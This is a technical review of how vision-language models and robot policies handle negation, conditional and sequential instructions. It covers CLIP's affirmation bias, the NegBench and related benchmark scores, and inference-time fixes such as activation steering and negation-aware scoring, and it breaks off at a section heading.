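# Negation, conditionals and multi-step instructions in vision-language models and robots

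## What negation, conditions and sequences require of a model

Vision-language models (VLMs) are AI models that take both images and text as input. Some rank pictures by how well they match a description, some answer questions about a photograph, and some control robots, using an extra component that produces movements. The meaning of the sentences they receive depends on both the words and how they are combined. Compositional understanding is the ability to work out a sentence's meaning from both. Negation, conditions and sequences of steps are everyday constructions that test this ability.

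*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the instructions used to train robot models, gives examples of a negation, a condition and a sequence. One command is for an apple "that is not rotten". Another is to wash the apple if the robot has already picked it up. The third is "pick up the apple and place it on the cutting board". The words are simple, and the difficulty is in combining them, which a model must do differently for each command.

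In the rotten apple example, a listener has to find the apples, exclude the rotten ones and hand over what is left. Because "rotten" names the thing to avoid, a listener who catches "apple" and "rotten" but misses the "not" will deliberately fetch a rotten apple. This tendency to treat a denied thing as if the speaker had affirmed it is called affirmation bias. The listener also has to get the scope of the negation right, meaning the part of the sentence it applies to. In "pick up the tomato but don't place it into the box", "don't" applies to the placing but not to the picking up.

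To follow the instruction "If you have picked up the apple, wash it", a robot must check a fact before choosing a branch, or course of action. The instruction states only one branch, so the robot must infer that it should wash nothing if the apple is still on the table. A single camera image may not settle the fact, because it concerns what the robot did earlier. Lee, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *If, Then, Otherwise*, study navigation commands that state both branches (if there is a coffee table in the kitchen, go to one place, otherwise go to another). They divide the task into evaluating the evidence in the scene, selecting the branch and carrying out the movement. An agent can fail at any of these steps, and its final position rarely shows which.

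To follow the cutting-board command, a listener must do the steps in order and link "it" back to the apple. A robot could get the order right without understanding the grammar, since it cannot put down an apple it has not picked up. "Wash the apple, then cut it" would be a stricter test, because both orders are possible and only one follows the command.

### Three kinds of model

A matching model turns an image into one vector (a list of numbers) and a text into another, and scores how well the two agree. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced the best-known one, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and its score is the cosine similarity of their outputs u and v:

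cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP first scales every vector to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and, as *Generative Models* (2026) points out, the dot product equals the cosine. In each training batch of N pairs, the encoders learn to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP's batch size of 32,768 gives more than a billion false pairs at every step. When choosing among captions, the model picks the one with the highest score.

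This design encodes the whole sentence as a single vector before comparing it with the image, so "not" can affect the result only by shifting that vector. Training rewards such a shift mainly when the batch contains another caption that differs in the negation and little else, which is presumably rare.

A generative VLM takes an image and a prompt and writes an answer. Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) lists the usual components: a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. In one common arrangement, set out formally in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, one for each patch. A small network called a projector maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the patches and the question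 as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. Each word of the question stays separately available while the model processes the image, so the model doesn't have to compress "not the red one" into a single vector, though this doesn't guarantee that it handles the phrase properly.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, lists three ways to control a robot with a vision-language model (VLM): have the VLM output movements as if they were text, attach a separate module that generates movements, or use the VLM as a planner that directs a simpler policy.

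π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, has a separate module, the action expert. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe its parts: an image encoder with 400 million parameters, a language model with 2.6 billion and an action expert with 300 million. The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. Take a short stretch of demonstrated movement x₁ and some random noise x₀, and blend them:

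xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1

The action expert takes the blend xₜ, the time t and the output of the VLM backbone, and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from noise to the demonstrated movement. In use, it starts with fresh noise and repeatedly shifts it in the predicted direction until it has a movement to execute.

The action expert receives the instruction only through the backbone, as Wulff and Cangelosi stress, so any error the backbone makes in interpreting a negation carries over to the action expert. The flow-matching loss compares the model's movements only with demonstrated ones, so this training teaches a VLA how "not" changes an action only where "not" determined the demonstrated movement. Negations and conditionals each make up under 2% of instructions in the robot datasets that Wanna and colleagues audited. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), however, taught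 VLAs to follow negated commands in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, using a further training stage with images and instructions but no demonstrations of negated commands.

### Goal reached and constraint kept

People who share a kitchen or a workshop with a robot will give it instructions that contain exclusions ("anything but that one"), exceptions, conditions and ordered steps. Getting these wrong can be worse than doing nothing. Given Li and colleagues' command "Give me a tool, except the knife", a robot could follow most of the words and still hand over the knife.

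In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) had robots make sandwiches for someone who adds "I'm allergic to pickles". The remark contains no "not" and doesn't mention the sandwich, but it rules out an ingredient as firmly as any prohibition. In another request, which combines negation with a condition, the user asks the robot to leave out the tomatoes and, if there is ham or roast beef, to make a second sandwich for a friend.

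Success on such a command has two parts, which Li and colleagues write down explicitly. Let τ be the trajectory, the record of what the robot did, and ℓ the command. Let G(τ, ℓ) be 1 if the robot completed the task and C(τ, ℓ) be 1 if it kept the constraint. The trial succeeds only if

G(τ, ℓ) = 1 and C(τ, ℓ) = 1

and the success rate is the share of trials in which both hold. Either condition alone is too easy. An arm that never moves keeps every prohibition about knives, and an arm that hands over the nearest object will often complete the task of fetching a tool. If a command has several exclusions ("not the red one and not the biggest one"), C requires all of them.

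The same criterion fits conditionals. Lee and colleagues count a run as a conditional success when the agent reaches the final goal after passing any waypoints on the correct branch in order. An agent that reaches a plausible destination by the wrong branch fails.

### What makes a test fair

A robot that fails the knife command may have misunderstood "except", or it may have dropped the spoon. Distinguishing these causes requires an affirmative control, which is a plain command in the same scene that needs the same skill but contains no negation. Li and colleagues used two such controls on a physical arm. For each negated command, they ran 50 trials, plus 25 with a command that names the permitted action ("hand me the spoon") and 25 with one that names the excluded action ("hand me the knife"). The knife control detects a robot that has only learned to avoid knives, which would pass the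 negated test without understanding the command.

A fair test also needs minimal pairs, test items that differ only in the feature under study, such as "dog" and "no dog". Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on this principle in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. Its multiple-choice questions combine the right caption with hard negatives, wrong options that differ from it only in what they affirm or deny. In the chest X-ray part, the model chooses between lung opacity and atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung) in the control, and between lung opacity and no lung opacity in the negation test. A model that does well on the control but badly on the negation test can evidently recognise something in an X-ray but has trouble with polarity, which is whether a statement affirms or denies.

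The natural minimal pair for conditionals is the same form of command with a true condition and with a false one. If every condition in a test were true, a model could ignore the "if" clause, always take the first branch and score 100%. Lee and colleagues avoid this by including conditions about objects that are elsewhere in the building but not in the room in question.

Finally, interpreting a score requires knowing the chance level. Guessing among four captions gives 25% accuracy, and guessing between two gives 50%. For a robot, the chance level depends on the scene. Li and colleagues include the command "place any food except the chips on the plate", for which fries and a hamburger are both acceptable. A robot that picks one of the three foods at random obeys the constraint two times in three. If it completes 90% of its placements, it will score about 60% without understanding the command.

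Generative VLMs need a further baseline because they can often guess an answer from the wording of the question. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* pairs each run with a "blind" run, in which the same model gets the same text without the image. The difference between the two results measures how much the image contributed.

Sample size matters too. With n trials and a chance level p, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 50 trials and p = 0.5, that is about 7 percentage points, so a score of 60% is consistent with guessing.

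### Reading a score against chance

With a control and a chance level in hand, the pattern of scores points to a cause.

| Affirmative control | Test of the construction | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Far below chance | The model follows the word that the command mentions and misses the "not" |
| High | Near chance | The model uses the nouns, but ignores the part of the instruction that decides the case |
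| Near chance | Near chance | The model ignores the instruction altogether, or cannot see what it needs to see |
| High | High | The model understands the construction, at least in cases like these |

A score far below chance is more informative than other bad results because guessing would not produce it. On one set of photographs, Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP answered 82% of questions correctly when the right caption was affirmative and 3% when it was negated, where guessing gives 25%. A model that ignores the word "not" would score this badly. If a picture shows a dog and no cat, the right caption says that the image does not include a cat, and a wrong one says that it does not include a dog. Such a model would almost always choose the wrong caption, because it mentions the dog that is in the picture.

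An average score can completely hide differences between question types. Most of the CLIP-style models in that study scored at or slightly above 25% over all question types together, which on its own would look like guessing. Similarly, a model that always takes the first branch of a conditional scores 100% when the condition is true and 0% when it is false, but averages 50% on a balanced test. Scores therefore need to be split by type before they are interpreted.

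The rule also applies to robots, with some caution. If there are two tools on the table and the arm is competent, a robot that ignores the instruction should avoid the excluded tool about half the time. A robot that reaches for whatever the command names should almost never avoid it, and VLAs trained only on affirmative instructions do fail most exclusions. These interpretations are inferences, though, and a habit can produce the same results. An arm that always grabs the left-hand object will appear to have an affirmation bias if the excluded knife is always on the left.

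### Could a planner take care of the logic?

The robot policy arguably does not need to understand negation, conditions or sequences itself. In *Hi Robot*, a VLM planner reads the full request together with the camera images and issues short commands, such as "pick up one slice of bread", which a VLA carries out. The planner runs again every second, or as soon as the user says something new. The VLA does not need to be told about the pickle allergy, because the planner never tells it to pick up a pickle. Wanna and colleagues acknowledge that conditionals may matter less where an external language model does the planning, but they think negation may still be crucial for short, single-action commands.

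But the planner then has to combine the words correctly, and it is usually a generative VLM with weaknesses of its own. Li and colleagues tried a simple version, in which a small VLM rewrites each command before the policy sees it. It turned "pick up the drink that is not red" into "pick up the green drink", which is the kind of rewrite the objection relies on. But it also turned "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate", so even a perfect policy could not have known to exclude the chips.

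Experiments can measure how much a planner achieves by comparing a planner-led robot with the policy alone, or rewritten commands with the originals. Lee and colleagues also eliminate the planner's mistakes by using an oracle, which determines from the scene's records which condition holds. The oracle replaces the whole conditional with a plain instruction to go to the right place, and an unchanged navigation agent then follows that instruction. If branching logic were the main obstacle, success should rise sharply. Any remaining failures must have another cause, such as difficulty finding the object or getting to it.

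## How image-text matching models fail on negation

A small calculation shows how a matching model can get a negation backwards. Let k, t and n be three vectors of length 1, at right angles to one another, standing for a kitchen, a toaster and the word "no". Suppose that the text encoder simply adds up the words it recognises, and that "no" gets a small weight because it corresponds to nothing visible. The text "kitchen with no toaster" becomes

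k + t + 0.2n

A photograph of a kitchen with a toaster has the vector k + t, and a photograph of a kitchen without one has the vector k. The cosine similarities are

with a toaster: 2 / (√2.04 × √2) ≈ 0.99

without a toaster: 1 / (√2.04 × 1) ≈ 0.70

so a search for kitchens with no toaster returns the kitchens with toasters first. Giving "no" more weight would not help. It lengthens the text vector, which lowers both scores by the same factor, and the kitchen with the toaster stays ahead. The order changes only if "no" acts on the toaster and cuts its weight in the text from 1 to below about 0.41. Adding up words cannot do that. It also gives "toaster with no kitchen" exactly the same vector.

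Real text encoders do more than add up words, but CLIP's scores look a lot like the toy ones. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, compared CLIP's rankings for queries such as "a dog" and "no dog" on photographs from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. When the query simply names an object, an image that contains it outscores one that doesn't 88% of the time. Adding "no" barely changes the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. For "no dog", an image without a dog should outscore an image with one. Across objects, the image without the object scored higher in only 11% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, so a query with "no" finds the object about as well as a query without it.

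Queries about two objects fail in the same way. Images containing neither object never had the highest average score for "neither A nor B", whichever pair of objects was tested. CLIP's score for a compound query mostly follows the average of its scores for the two objects, whatever word joins them. Even for "A and B", the score correlates better with that average (0.82) than with the lower of the two scores (0.74), which a strict "and" would follow.

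Alhamoud and colleagues looked for this affirmation bias in the text vectors. For each object, they wrote 24 affirmative captions ("This image includes a cat") and 24 negated ones, then projected the vectors onto two dimensions. CLIP's vectors for affirmative and negated captions overlapped. Vectors from a text-only sentence encoder separated clearly by object and by whether the caption was negated, so a single vector can encode both. But a two-dimensional projection can hide differences. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) could tell whether a caption was negated from the intermediate layers of CLIP's text encoder. CLIP therefore does encode negation, but its final score makes little use of that information.

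### Why training leaves the error in place

CLIP's training does little to correct this error. In a batch that contains the toaster-free kitchen and its caption, "kitchen with no toaster", the faulty text vector scores 0.70 against its own photograph and 0 against photographs of dogs, beaches and cars. The true pair scores far higher than the others, so training barely adjusts the encoders. Training would penalize the error heavily only if the batch also contained a photograph of a kitchen with a toaster, which would score 0.99, or the caption "kitchen with a toaster", which would score 0.71 against the toaster-free photograph and narrowly beat the right caption. Sammani and colleagues point out that even very large batches rarely contain two captions that differ only in the negation.

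This explanation is a special case of an older one. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of the captions in two standard image-search tests, so that "the grass is eating the horse" might become "eating the grass horse the". Most models lost little accuracy. A model can therefore do well at image search by treating a caption as a "bag of words", using which words occur and ignoring how they combine. Contrastive training optimises for the same kind of search, so the researchers suggest that it does little to make models learn more than this. Their experiment tested word order, but the explanation also applies to negation. Like the toy encoder, a bag-of-words model can detect that a caption contains "no" but not what the "no" applies to.

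Some researchers argue that the design of these models prevents them from handling negation properly, however good the training data. *SpaceVLM* (2025) makes this claim about any model that represents a text by a single vector. In *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), Kang, Song and colleagues offer a geometric proof. They list conditions that an ideal vector space should meet, and find that these force the vector for "no cat" to be the exact opposite of the vector for "cat". But reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "no cat" and "no dog" would be exactly as similar as "cat" and "dog". The researchers want "no cat" and "no dog" to be more similar than that, since both are true of almost every picture of anything else. The contradiction is real, but it may not matter for image search, which compares texts with images and never needs to compare "no cat" with "no dog".

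*Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument based more closely on how the models learn. The images that match "a cat without a dog" contain no dogs, so pulling the caption's vector towards those images rewards a cat component but not a dog component. Since the vector has a fixed length, any dog component, positive or negative, leaves less for the cat component, so the best value for the dog component is zero. With that value, two images that differ only in that one also contains a dog get the same score. The dog component would have to be negative to give the image with the dog a lower score.

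The proof is idealised because it treats concepts as directions at right angles and covers only the part of training that pulls matching pairs together, not the part that pushes mismatched pairs apart. For the second part, the researchers argue separately that a model would learn a general reaction to the word "without" rather than a penalty for the particular object. The tie also depends on the set-up. In the kitchen example, a toaster weight of zero would be enough to give the right order, 0.98 against 0.69, because the toaster takes up part of the image vector's fixed length and leaves less for the kitchen.

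Even if the argument is correct, CLIP performs far below the limit it implies. The 11% result shows that CLIP scores images higher when they contain the excluded object, which is worse than ignoring the object. The scarcity of minimal pairs in training seems to explain this better.

### How NegBench tests negation

Early tests of negation in matching models were hard to interpret. One, CREPE, used templates that produced captions such as "There is no car has tire." Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better*, used a language model to write more fluent captions for 228,246 images. Matching models then chose between a true caption ("A woman walks her dog on the beach") and one that denies something visible ("A woman walks on the beach without her dog"). CLIP chose correctly 66% of the time, BLIP 64% and FLAVA 61%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy fell as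 captions became more complex. The weakness of this design is that the negated caption is always wrong, so a model that marked down every caption containing "no" or "without" would score 100%.

NegBench, a benchmark by Alhamoud and colleagues, includes questions whose right answer is a negated caption. It has about 79,000 test items, drawn from five sources and covering 18 task variations.

| Source | Retrieval items | Choice items |
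|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 10,000 | 11,828 |
| VOC2007 (photographs) | none | 10,064 |
| MSR-VTT (short videos) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| HardNeg-Syn (generated images) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | none | 3,657 |

Except for the X-rays, every problem appears in two wordings, one from a template and one paraphrased by the language model LLaMA 3.1, so the number of distinct problems is a little over half the total.

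To build the tests, the researchers list what each picture contains and which objects it lacks. They choose the missing objects using data on which objects often appear together, so a picture of people at a table might be listed as lacking a fork. For the retrieval task, they add a sentence such as "There is no fork in the image" before or after an existing caption. The model must then find the right picture in the whole collection. Performance is measured by recall@5, the share of queries for which the right picture is among the top five results.

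In the choice task, the model picks the correct caption for a picture from four options. Each caption affirms something ("This image includes A"), denies something ("This image does not include B") or does both ("This image includes A but not B"). The three wrong captions are hard negatives, which affirm something absent, deny something present or combine these errors. For one COCO photograph, the right answer is that the image includes a person but not a fork. The wrong answers are that it includes a fork but not a person, that it includes a fork, and that it does not include a person.

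HardNeg-Syn makes the comparison stricter by using pairs of images that differ in a single object. A language model generates a description of a scene with two related objects, such as an armadillo next to a cactus. The image generator Stable Diffusion then makes one image with both objects and another with instructions to leave the cactus out. An object detector checks that each image contains the right objects.

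### CLIP's scores

In retrieval, negation did moderate harm on ordinary photographs. OpenAI's CLIP fell from 54.8% to 48.0% recall@5 on COCO, a loss of 6.8 points, and two CLIP models trained on other web data lost 7.6 and 7.7. The losses were larger on the generated images, where the collection contains a near-copy of the right picture with the excluded object in it. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had trained further on captions with rearranged words, lost 23.0 points. Even CoN-CLIP, which Singh and colleagues had trained specifically on negated captions, lost 18.0. (How well such retrieval scores measure negation is in dispute, partly because several pictures may fit a caption when only one counts as correct.)

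The choice task showed much more serious problems. The best released model answered about 39% of the COCO questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. That average combines very different results. CLIP's scores on VOC2007 also varied widely, with 82% on affirmative questions and 3% on negated ones.

Ignoring the "no" would produce a score as low as 3%, but guessing would not. The toy encoder shows how ignoring it leads to wrong answers. In one question, the image contains a motorbike and no person. With p for person and m for motorbike, the four captions score as follows.

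| Caption | Toy vector | Score against the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| No person (correct) | p + 0.2n | 0 |
| A person, but no motorbike | p + m + 0.2n | 0.70 |
| A person | p | 0 |
| No motorbike | m + 0.2n | 0.98 |

The caption that negates the only object in the picture scores highest. The correct caption ties for last because the only object it mentions isn't there. The same encoder does well on an affirmative question about the motorbike, since "a motorbike" scores 1.00 and "no motorbike" scores 0.98. CLIP's actual choices fit this account. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most CLIP-style models choose negated captions too often, typically ones that negate something visible.

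*HANCLIP* (Le, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) reports NegBench accuracy by question type for several unmodified models, including LongCLIP and SmartCLIP, two CLIP variants built to handle longer captions. The letters B and L refer to the size of the image encoder.

| Model | Affirmed | Negated | Both in one caption | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (B/32) | 69% | 7% | 39% | 39% |
| CLIP (L/14) | 62% | 8% | 42% | 38% |
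| LongCLIP (L/14) | 65% | 11% | 34% | 37% |
| SmartCLIP (L/14) | 61% | 13% | 32% | 36% |

Purely negated questions are by far the hardest. Le and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an anchor, because "no person" gives the model nothing to find in the picture, whereas "a motorbike but no person" gives it a motorbike. On the mixed questions, the toy encoder would score "no motorbike" (0.98) higher than "a motorbike but no person" (0.70) and so get nearly all of them wrong. CLIP gets about 40% right, so its vectors evidently reflect more of the sentence than a sum of its nouns would.

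### Larger encoders and medical models

Making the model bigger did not solve the problem. Alhamoud and colleagues compared image encoders with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters. The largest did better than the smallest on COCO (32% against 24%) and VOC2007 (38% against 27%), but worse on the generated images (37% against 45%) and the videos. Two newer models, SigLIP and AIMV2, were stronger at ordinary retrieval but did not close the gap on the choice questions. SigLIP's result is not surprising. Its training replaces CLIP's comparison across the batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-text pair, but this does not supply the minimal pairs that the batches lack.

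On the chest X-rays, BioMedCLIP, a model trained on images and text from scientific publications, scored 15.8 points lower on the negation test than on the affirmative control (24.6 in another version of the paper). CONCH scored 33.2 points lower. CONCH was designed for pathology slides, but unfamiliar images alone should not produce such a drop, because the control used X-rays too. Failures on negation matter in practice because radiologists routinely record what they did not find. A search tool that treats "no evidence of pneumonia" as "pneumonia" would return the wrong patients' scans.

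### How the design affects the scores

A model with affirmation bias is likely to get many of the multiple-choice questions wrong, because in about two thirds of them no affirmative caption is correct, and the options often include a caption that denies something visible. The questions therefore expose the bias well, but the overall average depends heavily on the mix of questions. On Le and colleagues' figures, CLIP would score 69% on a test with only affirmed questions and 7% on one with only negated questions.

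Fixed sentence patterns can also raise or lower a model's score for reasons that have little to do with meaning. On the template versions, CoN-CLIP had the best score on captions that affirm one thing and deny another, but scored 0% on affirmative questions on both sets of photographs, because it had learned to favour one form of sentence. Paraphrasing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the underlying claim still comes from the same three patterns.

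In the retrieval task, the negated caption is one sentence longer than the original, so some of the 7-point loss might come from the extra sentence rather than the negation. A fairer control would add an affirmative sentence of the same length about something that is in the picture and compare the two losses.

The labels are another source of error. COCO labels cover 80 kinds of object and VOC2007 labels only 20, and annotators can miss things that are small or half hidden. When Kim and colleagues built their own test from COCO, they ran a detector over the images to filter out such cases. The video labels, which LLaMA 3.1 generated from captions, are riskier because a caption that doesn't mention walking is weak evidence that nobody walks, and an object detector cannot check an action. One of the CLIP models did unusually well on the images generated by Stable Diffusion, and Alhamoud and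 colleagues think this is because both models were trained on the same web collection, LAION.

These flaws would add noise or shift scores, but they could hardly explain a score of 3% where guessing gives 25%. NegBench's narrow range of negations is a more important limitation. Most of its questions are about whether an object is present, and denied events appear only in the video part ("riding, not walking"). It does not separately test denied relations ("the cup is not on the table"), denied properties ("the apple is not rotten") or quantifiers ("not all the cups are clean"), so a model that passed every question might still misunderstand such sentences. These are harder in principle because the model has to work out which part of the sentence the "not" applies to. In "not all the cups are clean", for example, it cannot simply check that there are no cups.

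FACTOR-Bench, by Alshehri and colleagues, covers more logical words, including "or" and "neither", and has a smaller set with double negations. It too asks only about the presence of objects. Its main part has 1,100 two-way choices, and the negated caption is right about half the time, so a model gains nothing by consistently favoring or avoiding "no". CLIP scored 58% on simple negations and 54% on "neither A nor B", where guessing gives 50%. These scores are much higher than 3%, but the same weakness should produce them when the options are "bicycle" and "no bicycle", because both captions mention the same object and a model that makes little use of "no" can barely tell them apart.

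### Scores of newer models

Several papers have since reported NegBench scores for other matching models. On the COCO questions, OpenAI's original CLIP (B/32) scored 39.2% in tests by Kang and colleagues, 39.3% in tests by Alshehri and colleagues and 39.4% in tests by Le and colleagues, although an appendix table in the original NegBench paper lists 16%. Kang and colleagues also tested SigLIP (26%), CoCa (22%) and BLIP (21%).

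Kim and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing nine models. This table lists eight of them alongside their ordinary recall@5 on COCO.

| Model | COCO choice | VOC2007 choice | Ordinary recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (B/32) | 24.4% | 27.2% | 65.3% |
| CLIP (L/14) | 25.4% | 25.3% | 70.8% |
| CLIP (H/14) | 30.2% | 31.9% | 73.2% |
| EVA-02 (L/14) | 31.5% | 31.9% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP (B/16) | 28.8% | 31.1% | 72.3% |
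| SigLIP 2 (B/32) | 27.1% | 27.3% | 73.2% |
| SigLIP 2 (L/16) | 25.2% | 24.1% | 77.1% |
| SigLIP 2 (So400m) | 23.9% | 23.8% | 78.0% |

The CLIP (B/32) score here is 24%, not 39%, apparently because Kim and colleagues used versions of CLIP trained on LAION data instead of OpenAI's own. That would also explain the higher ordinary recall. If so, changing the training data moved the score by 15 points, more than any difference in model size did within the table.

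Google's SigLIP 2 is the best of these models at ordinary retrieval, but its largest version has the lowest choice scores in the table. As its three versions grow, they get better at ordinary retrieval and slightly worse at the negation questions. With 5,914 distinct COCO questions, the standard error is about half a point, so the fall from 27.1% to 23.9% is probably more than chance. Adding a negation to the query still lowers the largest SigLIP 2's retrieval score from 78.0% to 71.5%, a drop of 6.5 points, compared with 7.4 for the smallest CLIP in the table.

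Models with these averages near 25% could again have scored very low on negated questions. On FACTOR-Bench, SigLIP 2 scored 60% on simple negations, 2 points more than CLIP. SigLIP 2, released in February 2025, is the most recent model family in any of these comparisons, so they don't show how matching models released in 2026 would score.

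## Correcting matching models without retraining them

A matching model that fails on "no toaster" may lack the information that the caption is negated, or it may have that information but use it too little. In the first case, the missing information has to be added, most obviously by training the model further. In the second, a correction at inference time might be enough, without changing the encoders.

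### Where CLIP processes "no"

*How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) traced the word "no" through CLIP's text encoder. Each of the encoder's 12 layers produces one vector for every position in the sentence, including the full stop and an invisible end marker. The last layer's vector at the end marker becomes the vector for the whole text.

One test used 490 photographs from VALSE, an older benchmark. Each photograph comes with a true and a false sentence that differ only in the negation, such as "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP scored the true sentence higher 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

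Their method, causal tracing, is a kind of transplant. They ran the negated sentence through the encoder and saved all its vectors. Then they ran the affirmative sentence, but replaced the vector at one layer and one position with the saved one. If s₊ is the photograph's score with the affirmative sentence, s₋ its score with the negated sentence and s* its score after the transplant, the effect of that vector is

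(s₊ − s*) / (s₊ − s₋)

A value of 1 means that this one vector accounts for the whole difference between the sentences, and 0 means that it contributes nothing.

Up to layer 3, almost all of the effect was at the position of "no". At layer 4, it dropped sharply there and moved to the full stop and the end marker, and from layer 8 it was concentrated at the end marker. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and one head in layer 4 connects the full stop to "no" especially strongly, so it probably causes much of this shift.

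The word "no" therefore affects CLIP's output, at least when CLIP gets the answer right. The tracing covers only the 153 pairs that CLIP classified correctly by a clear margin, because the formula breaks down when the two sentences get nearly the same score. As Quantmeyer and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore cannot explain the errors. The attention to "no" looked the same in right and wrong answers, but the size of the object did make a difference. Among photographs that show the object, accuracy was 85% when it filled at least a tenth of the picture. Some of the errors on this test may therefore be failures to recognize the object.

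### Steering CLIP towards negation

Sammani and colleagues looked for the negation signal with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. They took 4,000 COCO captions and had a language model write a negated version of each, varying the wording so that the probe could not rely on one phrase. For every caption, they saved the end marker's vector h at each layer. They then trained the probe to find weights w such that w · h separates negated captions from affirmative ones.

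The classifier at layer 4 was right on at least 99% of unseen captions in all three CLIP models tested. Quantmeyer's team saw the signal reach the end of the sentence at the same layer.

The weights also give a direction in the vector space, pointing from affirmative captions towards negated ones. To steer the model, the researchers scale w to length 1, call the result ŵ, and replace h at every layer with

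h′ = (1 − α)h + α‖h‖ŵ

The factor ‖h‖ gives the added part the same length as the original vector. The best value of α was 0.13, and much larger values damaged the rest of the caption's meaning. CLIP's weights do not change, and training the classifier requires no images.

To test the steering, they wrote SimpleNeg, a set of 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", and used them to search 25,000 COCO photographs. Several photographs may fit a query, so a generative VLM, Qwen3-VL, judges the results. A retrieved photograph counts as correct only if the judge finds both that it shows what the query asks for and that the excluded object is absent. The table gives the share of queries for which the top result was correct, as judged by three sizes of Qwen3-VL. The middle column is a CLIP that Alhamoud and colleagues had trained further on negated captions.

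| Judge | Plain CLIP | CLIP trained on negation | Steered CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 44.9% | 53.1% | 54.3% |
| 8 billion | 46.0% | 55.9% | 53.7% |
| 4 billion | 46.9% | 55.0% | 54.0% |

Steering clearly beats plain CLIP. Whether it beats further training depends on the judge, and the top scores are too close to tell, given a standard error of about 1.7 points on each. Steering has a larger lead in the share of queries with at least one correct photograph in the top five (98% against 88% with the largest judge). Only 53% of the photographs in steering's top fives were correct, but five independent draws at that rate would include at least one correct photograph about 98% of the time.

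The probe's 99% is also easier to reach than it looks. A probe would score 100% on the toy encoder from the previous section, which adds 0.2n to the text vector whenever the text contains "no", yet that encoder still ranks kitchens with toasters first. Such a probe detects that a caption contains a negation but not what is negated. It should give the same answer for "a cart but no cashier" and "a cashier but no cart", and steering pushes both captions in the same direction.

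Such a push would achieve nothing in the toy encoder but helps in CLIP, which suggests that CLIP's later layers can at least sometimes combine the signal with the right object. A comparison with a random direction of the same length would make this more convincing, but the researchers do not report one. A plot in *Not Just What's There* (2026) confirms that a caption and its negation still end up close together in CLIP's output.

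### Splitting off the denied phrase

Another way is to give CLIP only affirmative captions, which it handles much better than negated ones. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) presents Negation-Aware Evidence Scoring (NAES), which turns each negated caption into affirmative ones and combines their scores by rule.

A small separate text model called NegSplit first marks the negated part of the caption and the denied object in it. In "a kitchen with no toaster", it marks "with no toaster" and "toaster". NAES deletes the marked part, and CLIP scores the picture against "a kitchen", which gives a score A. CLIP also scores it against "a photo of a toaster", which gives the evidence e that a toaster is present. The final score is

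A′ = A + 0.3(c − e)g

Here c is a reference value that separates strong evidence from weak. Evidence above c lowers the caption's score and evidence below c raises it. The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the adjustment when the picture matches "a kitchen" poorly.

If the caption is just "no toaster", nothing remains after the deletion. NAES then reflects the evidence around the reference:

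R = 2c − e

With OpenAI's CLIP, c is about 0.27 for this step, so evidence of 0.30 for a toaster becomes a score of 0.24 for "no toaster", and evidence of 0.22 becomes 0.32. Subtracting the evidence reverses the ranking of the pictures, and c puts the scores on a scale comparable with those of affirmative captions. For "no chair and no table", NAES uses whichever evidence is stronger, so one visible chair is enough to give the caption a low score. The researchers estimated c as the point where presence and absence are equally likely, using a separate image collection labelled by an object detector.

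On NegBench's multiple-choice questions, NAES raised the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION data from 24.8% to 82.4% on COCO and from 27.6% to 93.0% on VOC2007. With OpenAI's CLIP, accuracy on COCO questions whose correct answer is purely negated rose from 6.8% to 84.5%. Deleting the denied phrase did not help on those questions (0.1%), while reflection alone raised accuracy to 68%.

In image search, the gain was smaller and came mostly from deleting the denial from the query, which roughly restores the ordinary caption that NegBench started from. Deleting the denial and merging the rankings from two wordings of the remaining text raised the recall@5 of OpenAI's CLIP on COCO from 47.9% to 54.9%, which matches its score for the original captions. Penalising pictures that seemed to contain the denied object added another 1.5 points.

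### Regions and subtraction

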